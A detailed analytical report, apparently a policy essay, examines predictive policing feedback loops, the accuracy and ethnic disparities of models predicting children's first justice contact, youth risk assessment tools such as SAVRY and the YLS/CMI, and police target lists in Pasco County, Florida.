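Residents' reports greatly reduce the error in the urn model. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for an urn that combines these reports with crimes found by police. If the two have equal weight, A's share in the example above settles at 73% instead of 100%. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods, the formula gives about 60%, when the correct figure is 57%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error, but three points is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one place. The formula assumes that people in both neighbourhoods report crime at its true rate, which is doubtful where many residents distrust the police. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway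 feedback even with many reported crimes.

They also propose correcting for this by discarding records in proportion to police attention. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the police would discard 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the right rates. To apply the same correction to children's risk scores, an agency would need to know how closely the police had been watching each child, which is harder to record than the location of a patrol car.

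### The Los Angeles trial

The best contrary evidence comes from a randomized trial that Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know who had picked them. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

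The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes roughly doubled, but the boxes it selected also had more crime. The number of arrests per reported crime was about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, Foothill.

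The study by Brantingham and colleagues is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed, but it does not show that either method was fair. If the analysts were already sending too many patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods and the algorithm did the same, arrests would have looked similar under both. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased, and that they had no data on stops that did not end in arrest.

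The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, so a crime that officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's map a week later. Any gradual drift would have affected both sides of the comparison.

Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasts based on the time and place of a few reported crimes. They say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, offences where police have more discretion, or personal information. Youth risk scores commonly use at least two of these. A burglary victim can tell the police where and when the crime happened, but usually not who did it. A child's name enters the data only after somebody has identified him, so victims' reports do much less to reduce police bias in individual scores than in maps.

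### A points system that counted stops

The rules for the Los Angeles list of "chronic offenders" created this kind of feedback loop, since each police contact added a point to a person's score and made another stop more likely. When Brayne asked an officer why he stopped people with high scores, the officer replied that a man might get stopped for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next, which made two points. Officers could also start a voluntary conversation and fill in a contact card as the man answered. Five contacts added as much to his score as an arrest with a handgun. His score could therefore keep rising even if the stops had no effect on his behaviour and he never committed another offence.

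It is less clear how often this happened. Police staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, for its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), that only contacts connected with a gun incident were supposed to count, although the rule was not in any document. Most people with a detailed score had fewer than five points for contacts. A few had between 20 and 45, which is implausibly many for two years of gun incidents and suggests that some officers were counting ordinary stops.

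The database listed 637 people. Officers who tried to check on or contact someone failed to find the person about 70% of the time. Some divisions ignored the points and chose people recommended by detectives or patrol officers, and 112 of the 637 had no points at all. The feedback loop therefore affected some people, but it probably did not determine most of the list. The department suspended the programme in August 2018.

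The Office of the Inspector General also looked up the ethnicity of the people then active on the list. It found that 53% were Latino and 31% were Black, close to those groups' shares of the department's arrests for violent crime, which were 49% and 34%. Both sets of figures come from decisions by the same police force, so the list could have matched the arrests just as closely even if officers had been arresting too many Black or Latino residents.

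## How well government records predict a first offence

The best predictor of an offence is usually an earlier offence, which a child with a clean record does not have. Kim and Cheng's study for BOCSAR, published in December 2025, tests how well other government records can predict a first offence. Kim and Cheng also wanted to test whether more data would help, as defenders of disappointing predictive models often claim. Rebutting that claim requires a dataset so large that collecting much more would hardly be feasible, and the linked New South Wales records come close to that.

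### The New South Wales models

The study covers 259,160 people born in the state from 1998 to 2000, with records on 458,963 of their parents. Kim and Cheng built 18 models, one for each age from 0 to 17. The age-12 model, for example, used only what agencies had recorded before a child turned 12 and left out children who already had justice contact, such as a formal caution.

Kim and Cheng trained each model on the oldest 80% of the cohort and tested it on the youngest 20%. An agency would also have to train a model on older children and apply it to younger ones. But the test group was born only months after the training group, so the study can't show how quickly a model would go out of date.

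Of the cohort, 5.1% had contact before 18. The models' AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, which is good for this field. A review that Kim and Cheng cite found an average of 0.74 across 79 models of reoffending, most of which could presumably use past offences. For ages up to 14, the models flagged 1 to 2% of children, and 32 to 55% of the flags were right. The newborn model flagged about 950 children a year, of whom 454 went on to have contact, or 11% of all the children who did. According to the study's summary, this share rises to 21% at age 12, although in the detailed results it peaks at age 9.

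The table converts these results into counts per 100,000 children. The age-12 column uses a precision of 50%, roughly what Kim and Cheng report for the years before 12.

| Per 100,000 children | Model at birth | Model at age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Will have contact before 18 | 5,100 | 5,000 |
| Found | 560 | 1,050 |
| Missed | 4,540 | 3,950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 610 | 1,050 |
| Correctly left alone | 94,290 | 93,950 |

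If precision at age 12 were 40%, the model would wrongly flag nearly 1,600 children. That number seems too high, because the model would then flag 2.6% of children, more than the 1 to 2% that Kim and Cheng report.

The models' reported accuracy was about 95%, but flagging nobody would have been 94.9% accurate. A model is more accurate than flagging nobody only if more than half its flags are correct, because each correct flag removes one error and each false flag adds one. The newborn model made 454 correct flags and about 496 false ones, so it was slightly less accurate than flagging nobody.

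The models had some predictive power, since a flagged child was about ten times as likely as the average child to have contact. To estimate roughly how many children a lower cut-off would wrongly flag, suppose that the scores of children who will and won't have contact follow two bell curves of equal width, and that AUC is 0.8. A cut-off low enough to find half of those who will have contact would also flag about 12% of everyone else. Per 100,000 children, it would correctly flag 2,500 and wrongly flag about 11,000.

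The models could hardly identify anyone after age 14. This is a serious weakness, since about 60% of the children who had contact before 18 first had it at 15 or later. The models presumably did poorly at these ages partly because the children with the most obvious warning signs had already had contact and dropped out of the data. A member of the Ministry of Justice's advisory panel suggested in 2026 that another reason may be how quickly children change between 11 and 15, which makes it risky to assume that earlier trends will continue.

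### Results for Aboriginal children

At ages 0 to 6 and at age 10, between 99.4 and 99.9% of the children the models flagged were Aboriginal. Of the roughly 950 newborns flagged each year, at most about six were not Aboriginal. At age 10, the model flagged only seven non-Aboriginal children in a test group of about 52,000, and all seven went on to have contact.

About 26% of Aboriginal children had justice contact, compared with about 5% of other children, but the models magnified this difference, flagging 20 to 30% of Aboriginal children and less than 1% of the rest. These figures imply that Aboriginal children made up 20 to 30% of all the children who later had contact. The newborn model therefore found roughly 40 to 55% of the Aboriginal children who would have contact, and almost none of the roughly 3,000 others each year. The overall figure of 11% is an average of these two very different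 results. An agency that used this model to fill places on a prevention programme would in effect have run a programme for Aboriginal children, without having decided to do so.

The models' accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower for Aboriginal children. BOCSAR's *Predicting first criminal justice contact before age 18*, the bureau's own summary, attributes this to a higher number of false positives, but they are only part of the reason. If 260 of 1,000 Aboriginal children will have contact, and the model flags 250 children and is right about half of them, it wrongly flags 125 and misses 135. Those 260 errors give an accuracy of 74%, the same as flagging nobody. The gap in accuracy therefore mostly reflects the gap in base rates, and misses contribute about as much to it as false flags.

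The false positive rate is a better measure of the harm. In this example it is 125 out of 740, or 17%, and Kim and Cheng report 10 to 20%. Among non-Aboriginal children it was below 1%. Precision and AUC were about the same in both groups, so a developer could truthfully say that a flag was equally reliable for either. Chouldechova's equation describes this conflict, which was worse here because sensitivity also differed. The gaps between boys and girls were much smaller.

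Aboriginality and sex were the two strongest predictors at birth and at ages five and ten. Being recorded as Aboriginal added about 9 percentage points to a child's predicted chance of contact, and being male added about 5. Removing Aboriginality from the data might not change much, because the newborn model could still use another of its top predictors, the number of years the mother had spent in Aboriginal public housing. By 15, nearly all the top predictors were school suspensions. These reflect the child's own behaviour more than the earlier predictors do, but they also depend on the school, and Kim and Cheng warn that bias may affect which pupils schools suspend.

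They also warn that Aboriginal families may appear in government data more often because agencies watch them more closely. The data rarely include things that might protect a child, such as support from relatives or a connection to culture. The newborn model may also have used some information that no agency would have had when the child was born. Kim and Cheng coded a child with records in several datasets as Aboriginal if the child was listed that way in at least two of them, and they seem to have counted records from any age.

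Kim and Cheng call the disparities clearly unacceptable for decisions such as bail. They suggest possible fixes, including penalizing false positives more heavily during training and ranking children only against others in their own group, but did not test either.

### Tests in England and the United States

In 2020 the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care published tests of machine learning in four English councils. The councils supplied three to seven years of data, and the researchers tried to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would go into care within a year of an assessment. None of the outcomes was offending, but the problem was otherwise similar, since seven of the eight occurred in 2 to 7% of cases.

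According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the social care models on average missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. The New South Wales models missed about the same proportion of children, and roughly half their flags were wrong, even though they had the records of an entire state.

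The researchers had decided in advance that a model would succeed if its average precision, which is its precision averaged over the whole range of cut-offs, was above 0.65. None of the 24 models met this target, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021). The target was demanding because random guessing scores about the base rate, and the New South Wales models would almost certainly have missed it too. Ten of the English models had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers gave this little weight because it came mostly from correctly identifying children who were not at risk.

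These failures are easy to exaggerate. Three out of five of the best model's flags were wrong, but Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a page on a campaign site, states that the model wrongly flagged three out of five children who were not in need of help. If 5% of children are at risk, a model that finds one in five of them and is wrong in 60% of its flags will wrongly flag fewer than 2% of the children who are not at risk.

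Rights for Children also describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams of researchers used almost 13,000 data points to try to predict six life outcomes in American families. No team predicted well, and the most complicated machine learning methods did no better than far simpler ones. The outcomes included school grades and eviction but not offending, so the contest is only indirect evidence about youth risk scores. Still, it counts against the idea that a more sophisticated method would predict well from the data agencies already hold.

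### Do simple warning signs do as well?

Schools can notice warning signs such as frequent absence without machine learning. The Ministry of Justice's *Patterns of education, social care and youth offending* (2026) shows how well such signs predict offending. It links school and police records for 3.13 million pupils in England, 5% of whom received a caution or sentence for an offence committed between the ages of 10 and 21. The table shows the results of using each of three signs as a rule for flagging children. The precision for suspension is calculated from the other published figures.

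| Rule: flag every child who was ever | Share of all pupils flagged | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently absent | 45% | 8% | 74% |
| Eligible for free school meals | 35% | 9% | 63% |
| Suspended | 15% | about 22% | 65% |

Persistent absence means missing at least 10% of school sessions in a year. Most children who offended had been persistently absent, but so had nearly half of all pupils, and 92% of the persistently absent had no caution or sentence. Suspension is a better predictor. About two-thirds of the children who offended had been suspended, a far larger share than the New South Wales models identified, but nearly four in five suspended children had no recorded offence.

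Of permanently excluded children, 53% received a caution or sentence, which makes exclusion look like the strongest sign, but some of them offended before they were excluded. In a companion Ministry of Justice report on children with an offence at 18 or younger, only 59% of those permanently excluded were first excluded in a term before their first offence. The figure was 85% for suspension and 97% for persistent absence. The rules in the table would therefore do somewhat worse as real predictions, and exclusion would do much worse than the 53% figure indicates. The comparison with New South Wales is also loose, because the English figures include offences by young adults.

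None of this shows whether machine learning would predict better than a well-chosen combination of simple signs. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Predicting children and young people’s risk of involvement in violence* should help to answer this. The company ResearchCore started the project in June 2025 with a grant of £94,094. It is linking police and council data, then comparing single warning signs, simple rules and machine learning. It will also check whether the same factors matter for children of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. The fund lists the project as ongoing and has published no results.

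### The 80% claim

The UK government's main statistic for early identification is that 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. It probably comes from the government's *Prolific Offenders* (2019), which gives the figure as 79%. The government's later *Youth Justice White Paper* says these offenders "first entered the justice system as children", and its press release *Youth justice overhaul to keep streets safer* says they "committed their first crime as a child". The data show only when the police or courts first dealt with a crime by each offender, not when that offender first committed one.

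A more serious problem is that the claim is based on looking back at the pasts of known offenders. The government has not published, alongside the claim, the share of cautioned or convicted children who become prolific adult offenders, but its own counts give a rough upper limit.

The UK government's *Prolific Offenders* (2017) defines an adult prolific offender as someone with at least 16 previous cautions or convictions, at least eight of them received at age 21 or over. It counts 211,945 such people among about 5.2 million offenders recorded between 2000 and 2016. If 79% of these prolific offenders started offending as children, that is about 167,400 people. The table shows two other groups who must also have started as children.

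| First caution or conviction as a child | People |
|---|---|
| Became prolific adult offenders | 167,400 |
| Most recent caution or conviction was at age 10 to 17 | 669,100 |
| Had at least four as a child and more as an adult, but did not meet either adult definition of prolific | 140,400 |
| Total | 976,900 |

On these figures, at most about 17% of the people who started offending as children had become prolific adult offenders. The true share was probably lower, because the table leaves out everyone who had one to three cautions or convictions as a child, had another as an adult and never became prolific. But some of the 669,100 were still under 21 in 2016 and may have become prolific since.

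The Ministry of Justice's *A Profile of Repeat Offending by Children and Young People* (2025) follows 1,266 people who had at least three convictions for offences committed as children and another for an offence at age 18, in 2019. Only 9% had eight or more convictions for offences committed between the ages of 18 and 22. The share rose with the number of youth convictions, from 6% of those with three to only 16% of those with ten or more.

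These percentages cover only people who had already offended as adults, so they are higher than they would be for all children with three convictions. But four years is a short time to collect eight convictions, and the data leave out many court cases from mid-2021 onwards, so the percentages would probably rise with longer and fuller records.

Many young people with less serious records have no further recorded offence. Another report in the Ministry of Justice's 2026 series covers young people in England whose first caution or non-custodial sentence was for antisocial behaviour or for theft and similar offences. Of these, 53% had no other recorded offence by the end of age 21, although those who started at 20 or 21 had little time to reoffend.

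The 80% claim is fair evidence that prolific offending often starts early and that waiting until adulthood would be a mistake, but it is a poor reason to treat a child with a first caution as a future prolific offender.

### Could more data or newer models remove the limit?

Kim and Cheng tested how much each dataset contributed to the age-10 model by removing one at a time and retraining the model. The AUC never fell by more than 0.02. When they trained models on a single dataset, birth registrations, police records, fines and child protection records each gave an AUC above 0.7, compared with 0.81 for all the datasets together. The datasets evidently overlap a great deal, so adding another of the same kind would probably bring only a small gain.

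A small gain in accuracy would not be enough. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if 5% of children go on to offend, a model would need an AUC of about 0.91 to find half of them with a precision of 50%. To find 80% of them with a precision of 80%, it would need an AUC of about 0.99.

There are still reasons to expect predictions to improve somewhat. Kim and Cheng had no direct data on household income or on whether a child spent time around people who committed crime. The What Works researchers thought that more cases might improve just over half of their models, though they doubted that older data would help. They also found no consistent benefit from adding the text of social workers' reports, but that result dates from 2020, and language models have since become far better at extracting information from text, so it doesn't settle whether the reports could help.

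Even better software can only use information that exists when it makes the prediction. Much of what decides whether a 12-year-old gets a caution at 16 happens after that, such as new friendships, a change of school, and whether a police officer is nearby. Newer models may well find more of the children who are already in visible difficulty, but no model seems likely to identify most of those who will first offend in their mid-teens, because many of them probably look ordinary at 12.

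A model needs to predict better than the people who now decide which children to refer, but it doesn't need to be perfect. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that a child would benefit from the help on offer. Kim and Cheng cite a British study of domestic violence in which a model identified 10 to 20% of future victims, compared with 1 to 4% under the existing method, but they made no such comparison for children. Teachers and social workers might already identify more than 21% of the children who will have justice contact, or far fewer.

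## Accuracy and bias of youth justice assessment tools

After an arrest or conviction, youth justice staff can interview a young person and his parents and read his records. Assessment tools turn what they learn into a rating. Two of the best known are SAVRY (the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth) and the YLS/CMI (the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory). Close to 40 US states have adopted such tools to help decide what should happen to young people on probation (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release*).

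### From interview to rating

SAVRY covers 24 risk factors in the young person's history, social circumstances and character. A trained worker follows a manual to rate each one low, moderate or high. For example, history of violence is rated low if there are no earlier violent acts, moderate if there are one or two, and high if there are three or more. The worker also notes which of six protective factors are present, then weighs all the answers without a formula and rates the overall risk of violence low, moderate or high. Researchers often add up the 24 ratings into a score out of 48, but this score does not determine the final rating. SAVRY is meant to inform treatment plans and decisions about release, as Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) explain in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*.

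The YLS/CMI has 42 items in eight areas: past offending, family, school or work, friends, alcohol and drugs, leisure, personality, and attitudes. The worker normally draws on files and interviews with the young person, parents and others, according to *The Utility of the YLS/CMI-SV for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore*. The worker then adds up the items, though staff can override the result.

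Both tools score circumstances that a child did not choose, though neither scores race. SAVRY's risk factors include exposure to violence, poor school achievement and "community disorganization", meaning disorder in the neighbourhood. A boy who lives in a disorderly neighbourhood, has seen violence at home and is behind at school will get a higher risk score than a boy with the same offences but none of these disadvantages.

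In *Probation Officer Assessments of Risk When the Youth Look Different*, Vincent, Munoz and Perrault (2021) analysed how 137 probation officers in five US states had rated 1,308 young people with SAVRY. Community disorganization contributed more to the officers' overall ratings than any other item, including the young person's history of violence. This may be sensible if the rating is used to decide who gets a mentor, but if it is used to decide who is locked up, some young people will lose their liberty partly because of where they live.

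### Do the tools work equally well for every group?

Across many studies, SAVRY has an AUC of about 0.71, but results vary by place. *The Predictive Validity of the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth* (Ortega-Campos, García-García and Zaldívar-Basurto, 2017) found an AUC of about 0.75 for the final rating among 594 young people in Spain. *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore* found an AUC of 0.72 for both the SAVRY and YLS/CMI totals in predicting any reoffending by young men. For violent reoffending, which SAVRY is meant to predict, its total had an AUC of only 0.65.

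Researchers have mostly found that such tools also work for ethnic minorities, according to *A Review of the Validity of Juvenile Risk Assessment Across Race/Ethnicity* (2018). In *Predictive validity of the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)*, Muir, Viljoen and colleagues (2020) judged SAVRY a reasonable tool for Indigenous young people on probation in Canada, but warned that Indigenous youths get higher scores and that the tool does not account for colonialism. Vincent, Chapman and Cook (2011) followed 480 boys for five years and found that total SAVRY scores predicted reoffending, with some variation between ethnic groups.

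Perrault, Vincent and Guy tested two tools for racial bias, using assessments that probation officers had completed in the course of their work (UMass Medical School, 2017). Tolan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that SAVRY's risk scores did not differ significantly by race. Viljoen and colleagues cite it as evidence that Black youths got higher scores on certain risk factors. Both could be right, because differences on individual risk factors can cancel out in the total score.

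A similar AUC in every group is only limited evidence that a tool is fair. Suppose that workers added five points to every Black youth's score. The ranking within each group would stay the same, and so would the AUC, but a Black youth would now get the same score as a more dangerous white youth. Researchers have to check calibration to find this kind of bias.

Two studies suggest that the same rating does not always reflect the same likelihood of reoffending in different groups. Li, Viljoen and colleagues (2020) studied SAVRY ratings of 573 young Canadians on probation, 445 of them white. Officers rated the Asian Canadians as lower risk, but they were not significantly less likely to reoffend, according to Palo Alto University's *SAVRY Predictive Validity in Asian Youth*. The sample included so few Asian Canadians that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

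In an Arizona State University thesis, Williams compared 1,934 Black and white youths with similar offences, families and neighbourhoods. Among those rated low-risk, Black youths were substantially more likely than white youths to return to the justice system. The tool may have underestimated their risk, but Williams suggests that closer surveillance and harsher supervision could also explain the gap. If so, raising Black youths' scores would improve calibration by building the effects of the extra surveillance into the tool.

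Vincent and colleagues tested whether officers were more lenient with youths of their own race, as they expected. Average ratings were about the same whether or not the officer and youth were of the same race. When certain problems were serious, such as poor school achievement or community disorganization, officers gave youths of their own race slightly higher overall ratings. The ratings also predicted reoffending about equally well in same-race and different-race pairs. These findings are evidence against favouritism, but if Black and white officers overrated Black youths to the same extent, comparing same-race and different-race pairs would not reveal it.

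Most research on SAVRY has been on boys. The manual indicates which risk factors may work differently for girls, but it leaves the worker to decide what to do about these differences.

### SAVRY and machine learning in Catalonia

Catalonia has unusually good data for comparing an assessment tool with machine learning. In 2010, 4,753 young people finished a youth justice sentence there for offences committed at ages 12 to 17. Staff had completed SAVRY for 855 of them near the end of their sentences. Tolan and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted which of these 855 would reoffend by the end of 2015. The machine learning results below are for logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, which did as well as a neural network.

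| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of the SAVRY items | 0.64 |
| Worker's final SAVRY rating | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on SAVRY items | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Machine learning on everything | 0.71 |

A few facts from the file therefore predicted reoffending better than a long professional assessment. The comparison puts SAVRY at a slight disadvantage because its final rating concerns violence, while the researchers counted any reoffending. Staff also tended to use it on higher-risk youths, who are harder to tell apart.

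The extra accuracy came with larger gaps in error rates. Among young people who did not reoffend, the machine learning models were almost twice as likely to flag a foreigner as a Spaniard. A follow-up study, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), reports that logistic regression on demographics and criminal history wrongly flagged boys at three or four times the rate for girls. The sum of the SAVRY items had roughly equal error rates for boys and girls and for Spaniards and foreigners, but it did less well for Maghrebi youths, whose families come from north-west Africa.

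Miron and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that the groups reoffended at different rates. The rate was 32% for Spaniards, 46% for foreigners and 55% for Maghrebi youths, and it was 40% for boys and 20% for girls. The other was that the models could use sex, nationality and facts closely related to them.

To test whether different base rates explained the gap in errors, the researchers added cases to the training data until the groups' rates matched. This removed much of the gap and lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. To test the second explanation, they transformed the data to hide information about sex or nationality. This also narrowed the gaps, but it lowered the AUC by about 0.06, which eliminated the advantage over SAVRY. Both causes therefore seem to have contributed to the gaps.

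Miron and colleagues matched the base rates only to diagnose the problem, and they do not recommend it as a remedy. Matching reduced the disparity partly by increasing the model's errors about Spaniards. Maghrebi youths still had worse error rates, and in one test the model wrongly flagged girls more often than boys. The data included only 108 girls, so small changes had large effects.

Deleting nationality would not be enough either. The SAVRY items record neither nationality nor sex, yet models trained on them alone still wrongly flagged too many Maghrebi youths.

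SAVRY has equal error rates for foreigners and Spaniards but unequal precision, so it is not simply fair where machine learning is unfair. Foreigners scored only about one point higher than Spaniards on SAVRY, although they reoffended much more often. If SAVRY flags 60% of reoffenders and 40% of non-reoffenders in both groups, roughly as its AUC implies, then 56% of the flagged foreigners would reoffend, compared with 41% of the flagged Spaniards. The impossibility results show that when base rates differ, a tool with equal error rates must have unequal precision.

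Which of these is the real unfairness depends partly on how the police treat each group. The studies measured reoffending by rearrest, and Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that stricter policing may have inflated the rearrest rate for some minorities. If so, SAVRY's small gap between the groups could be closer to the truth than the machine learning models' predictions.

### Youth as a risk factor

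Young people reoffend more than older adults, so being young raises a risk score. But courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive, more easily led and worse at thinking about consequences. Immaturity therefore makes a young person look more dangerous even though it also makes him less to blame.

In tools for adult defendants, age can have a large effect on the risk score. Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice, two American campaign groups, point out that the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, gives being 22 or younger as much weight as three or more violent convictions when it scores the risk of a new crime. They also quote an estimate by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that age alone explains almost 60% of the variation in COMPAS scores. A judge who sees only "high risk" may not realise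 that age is the main reason.

Age affects risk ratings even in tools made for young people. One of SAVRY's risk factors is early initiation of violence. A boy who was first violent at 9 gets a higher risk rating on this item than a boy who started at 15, though few people would blame a 9-year-old more than a 15-year-old.

Using the rating only to decide how much help to offer creates no conflict. For sentencing, Viljoen and colleagues describe a compromise called limited retribution, in which blame sets the range of penalties and risk affects only the choice within that range. This stops a high score from justifying more punishment than the offence deserves, but a boy could still get the harshest penalty in the range because he started offending young.

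Scores also go out of date as adolescents change. SAVRY and the YLS/CMI are meant to reflect these changes by including factors that can improve, such as drug use and friendships. Viljoen, Shaffer and colleagues (2017) tested whether the tools detect short-term change, using 509 assessments of 146 adolescents. The evidence was mixed, according to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Mixed Findings on the SAVRY’s and YLS/CMI’s Sensitivity to Short-term Changes*. Neither tool detected change better than a checklist of psychopathic traits, even though both were designed to track progress.

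Ratings on some items can never improve. A boy with three violent acts by the age of 13 will still rate "high" for history of violence at 17, even after four years without any. A worker using SAVRY can decide that the old violence no longer matters much, but the Catalan machine learning models allowed no such discretion. They relied most on sex, nationality, age, province and criminal history, none of which a young person can change by behaving better.

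### Does adopting a tool keep young people out of custody?

Supporters hope that assessment tools will reduce custody by showing judges which young people they can safely release. Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, 13 of them about adolescents, that compared decisions made with and without a tool. Nine of the 13 youth studies found that restrictive placements, such as detention before trial or custody after conviction, fell after agencies adopted a tool.

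The table gives their pooled results for adolescents and adults together. An odds ratio below 1 means placements were less common with a tool.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All restrictive placements | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| The same, without studies at serious risk of bias | 0.70 | 0.44 to 1.10 |
| Detention before trial | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Placement after conviction | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.26 |

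Without the weakest studies, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. The estimate hardly changed, though, so the better studies leave open whether the tools have an effect. Only one of the 22 studies was a randomized trial, and it concerned adults. Most of the others compared custody rates before and after a tool was introduced, often while American custody rates were falling anyway.

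Low-risk people seem to benefit most. Five of the six studies that separated people by risk found fewer placements among those rated low-risk. Results for high-risk people were mixed, and their placements rose in two studies.

The effect also depends on how often an area placed young people before. In a study of SAVRY and the YLS/CMI at six American probation sites, placements fell from about 46% to about 32% at two sites that had relied heavily on placement. They stayed about the same at three others and rose from 8% to 21% at a site that had placed very few young people. Unusually high or low rates tend to move back towards the average anyway, so the tools may not have caused all of these changes. Still, an agency that already sends few children to custody should be wary of claims that a tool will reduce that number.

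Staff can also ignore a tool or change it. At one of the six sites, officers assessed only 42% of the eligible youths. In Florida, after an adolescent allegedly murdered a British tourist, courts widened the criteria for detention and apparently adjusted their tool to match. The tool had previously helped to reduce detention, but it then made further reductions harder.

Reoffending did not rise at the sites where placements fell. This is probably the best argument for the tools, because it suggests that some of the young people in custody did not need to be there. But there was little sign that the tools reduced reoffending.

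### Effects on racial gaps

A tool can reduce custody for every group and still widen the relative gap between them. The Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative is an American programme that combines assessment tools with alternatives to detention. Across its sites, detention fell by 44% for youths of colour and 59% for white youths. If youths of colour had been twice as likely as white youths to be in detention at the start, they would have been about 2.7 times as likely by the end.

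In Multnomah County, Oregon, which took part in the same initiative, detention fell more for Black youths than for white youths. Staff had designed their tool to avoid racial bias. For example, young people got credit for having a responsible adult in their lives, where other tools might have used an intact family as the criterion. This wording may have helped, but the county was making other reforms at the same time, so nobody can tell how much.

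Viljoen and colleagues found only six studies with results for ethnic minorities and judged the evidence insufficient. All six were about short pretrial checklists, so they provide no evidence on SAVRY or the YLS/CMI.

A later review by Lawson (2024) covered more studies of both youth and adult tools. According to a summary from UMass Medical School, ten articles found no effect on racial gaps, eight found that the gaps had narrowed and three found that they might have widened. In one of those three, white people on probation received longer sentences. These counts make it unlikely that tools usually make racial gaps much worse, but they do not show that tools reliably narrow them, because a tally gives weak and strong studies equal weight. *A systematic review of systems-level strategies to reduce disproportionate minority contact* (2024) found that adopting a risk tool was the most common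 strategy for reducing racial gaps in youth justice, and concluded that efforts must focus specifically on those gaps.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of assessment tools reply that the alternative is unaided judgement, which has its own biases. Kent and colleagues argue that even a small improvement in accuracy and fairness would make tools the lesser evil. Berk and Elzarka say tools should be compared with current practice, since any method will make some mistakes and treat some people unfairly.

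Current practice can be unequal. Papalia, Shepherd and colleagues (2019), in *Disparities in Criminal Justice System Responses to First-Time Juvenile Offenders*, studied 53,632 young people in Australia after their first offence. Indigenous youths were more likely to get a court summons instead of diversion, even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and the charges.

That finding supports the defenders, but it also exposes a weakness in the tools, because a summons can leave a longer record that counts against a young person in later assessments. *Are there a lot of rules at home?*, an analysis of the version of the YLS used in New South Wales, calls such assessments a "racist technology of government" and places them in a line of tools that critics accuse of disguising social oppression. This criticism goes too far if it implies that caseworkers would be fairer without a tool,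 which nobody has shown. But the paper is right that a question about family life can look neutral and still count poverty or past discrimination against a child.

The case for using tools instead of unaided judgement is stronger on accuracy than on bias, because there is far less evidence on which of the two treats ethnic groups more equally. Tools also leave room for human discretion. Vincent and colleagues cite research finding that, under one set of structured sentencing guidelines for young people, officials were more likely to override the recommendation when the youth was Black.

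A written rating makes this kind of bias easier to find. An agency that records each rating, each override and what happened afterwards can check whether its staff treat Black youths differently from white youths with the same rating.

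## Police target lists in Pasco County and New South Wales

Police can use a target list to start stopping and visiting a child because they expect him to offend, and they don't need a judge's approval. Staff complete an assessment tool after an arrest or conviction, and a judge often decides what follows from the rating. Two police target lists are unusually well documented. Lawyers who sued the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, obtained internal emails and body-camera video, and a police watchdog in New South Wales, Australia, obtained the case files.

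### Two lists in Pasco County

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County in 2011 and set up a large intelligence programme. His office kept two lists, which are easy to confuse.

One was the list of "prolific offenders". An algorithm used criminal histories and social networks to pick out people who might break the law, according to *The man behind the machine* (Tampa Bay Times, 2020). Deputies then went to their homes, even when there was no evidence of a crime. Many of the people listed were under 18, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff.

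The other list named schoolchildren who might "fall into a life of crime". The sheriff's office built it from data such as school grades and child welfare records, and by late 2020 it included more than 400 children. The office told the Tampa Bay Times that only deputies who worked in schools used the list, and only to offer support and mentoring. The office did not tell the children or their parents about the list, so no parent could correct a mistake or turn down the attention. The local schools superintendent defended the arrangement and called the sheriff "a great partner".

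The evidence of harassment concerns the first list. Wilson reports that during "prolific offender checks", deputies looked for reasons to fine the household, such as long grass, a missing house number, an unvaccinated pet or a car with windows tinted too dark. In one video, a deputy tells a mother that they are writing her citations because her son is on the list. In another, deputies go behind a house late at night and knock on a man's window to get him to come out for a citation.

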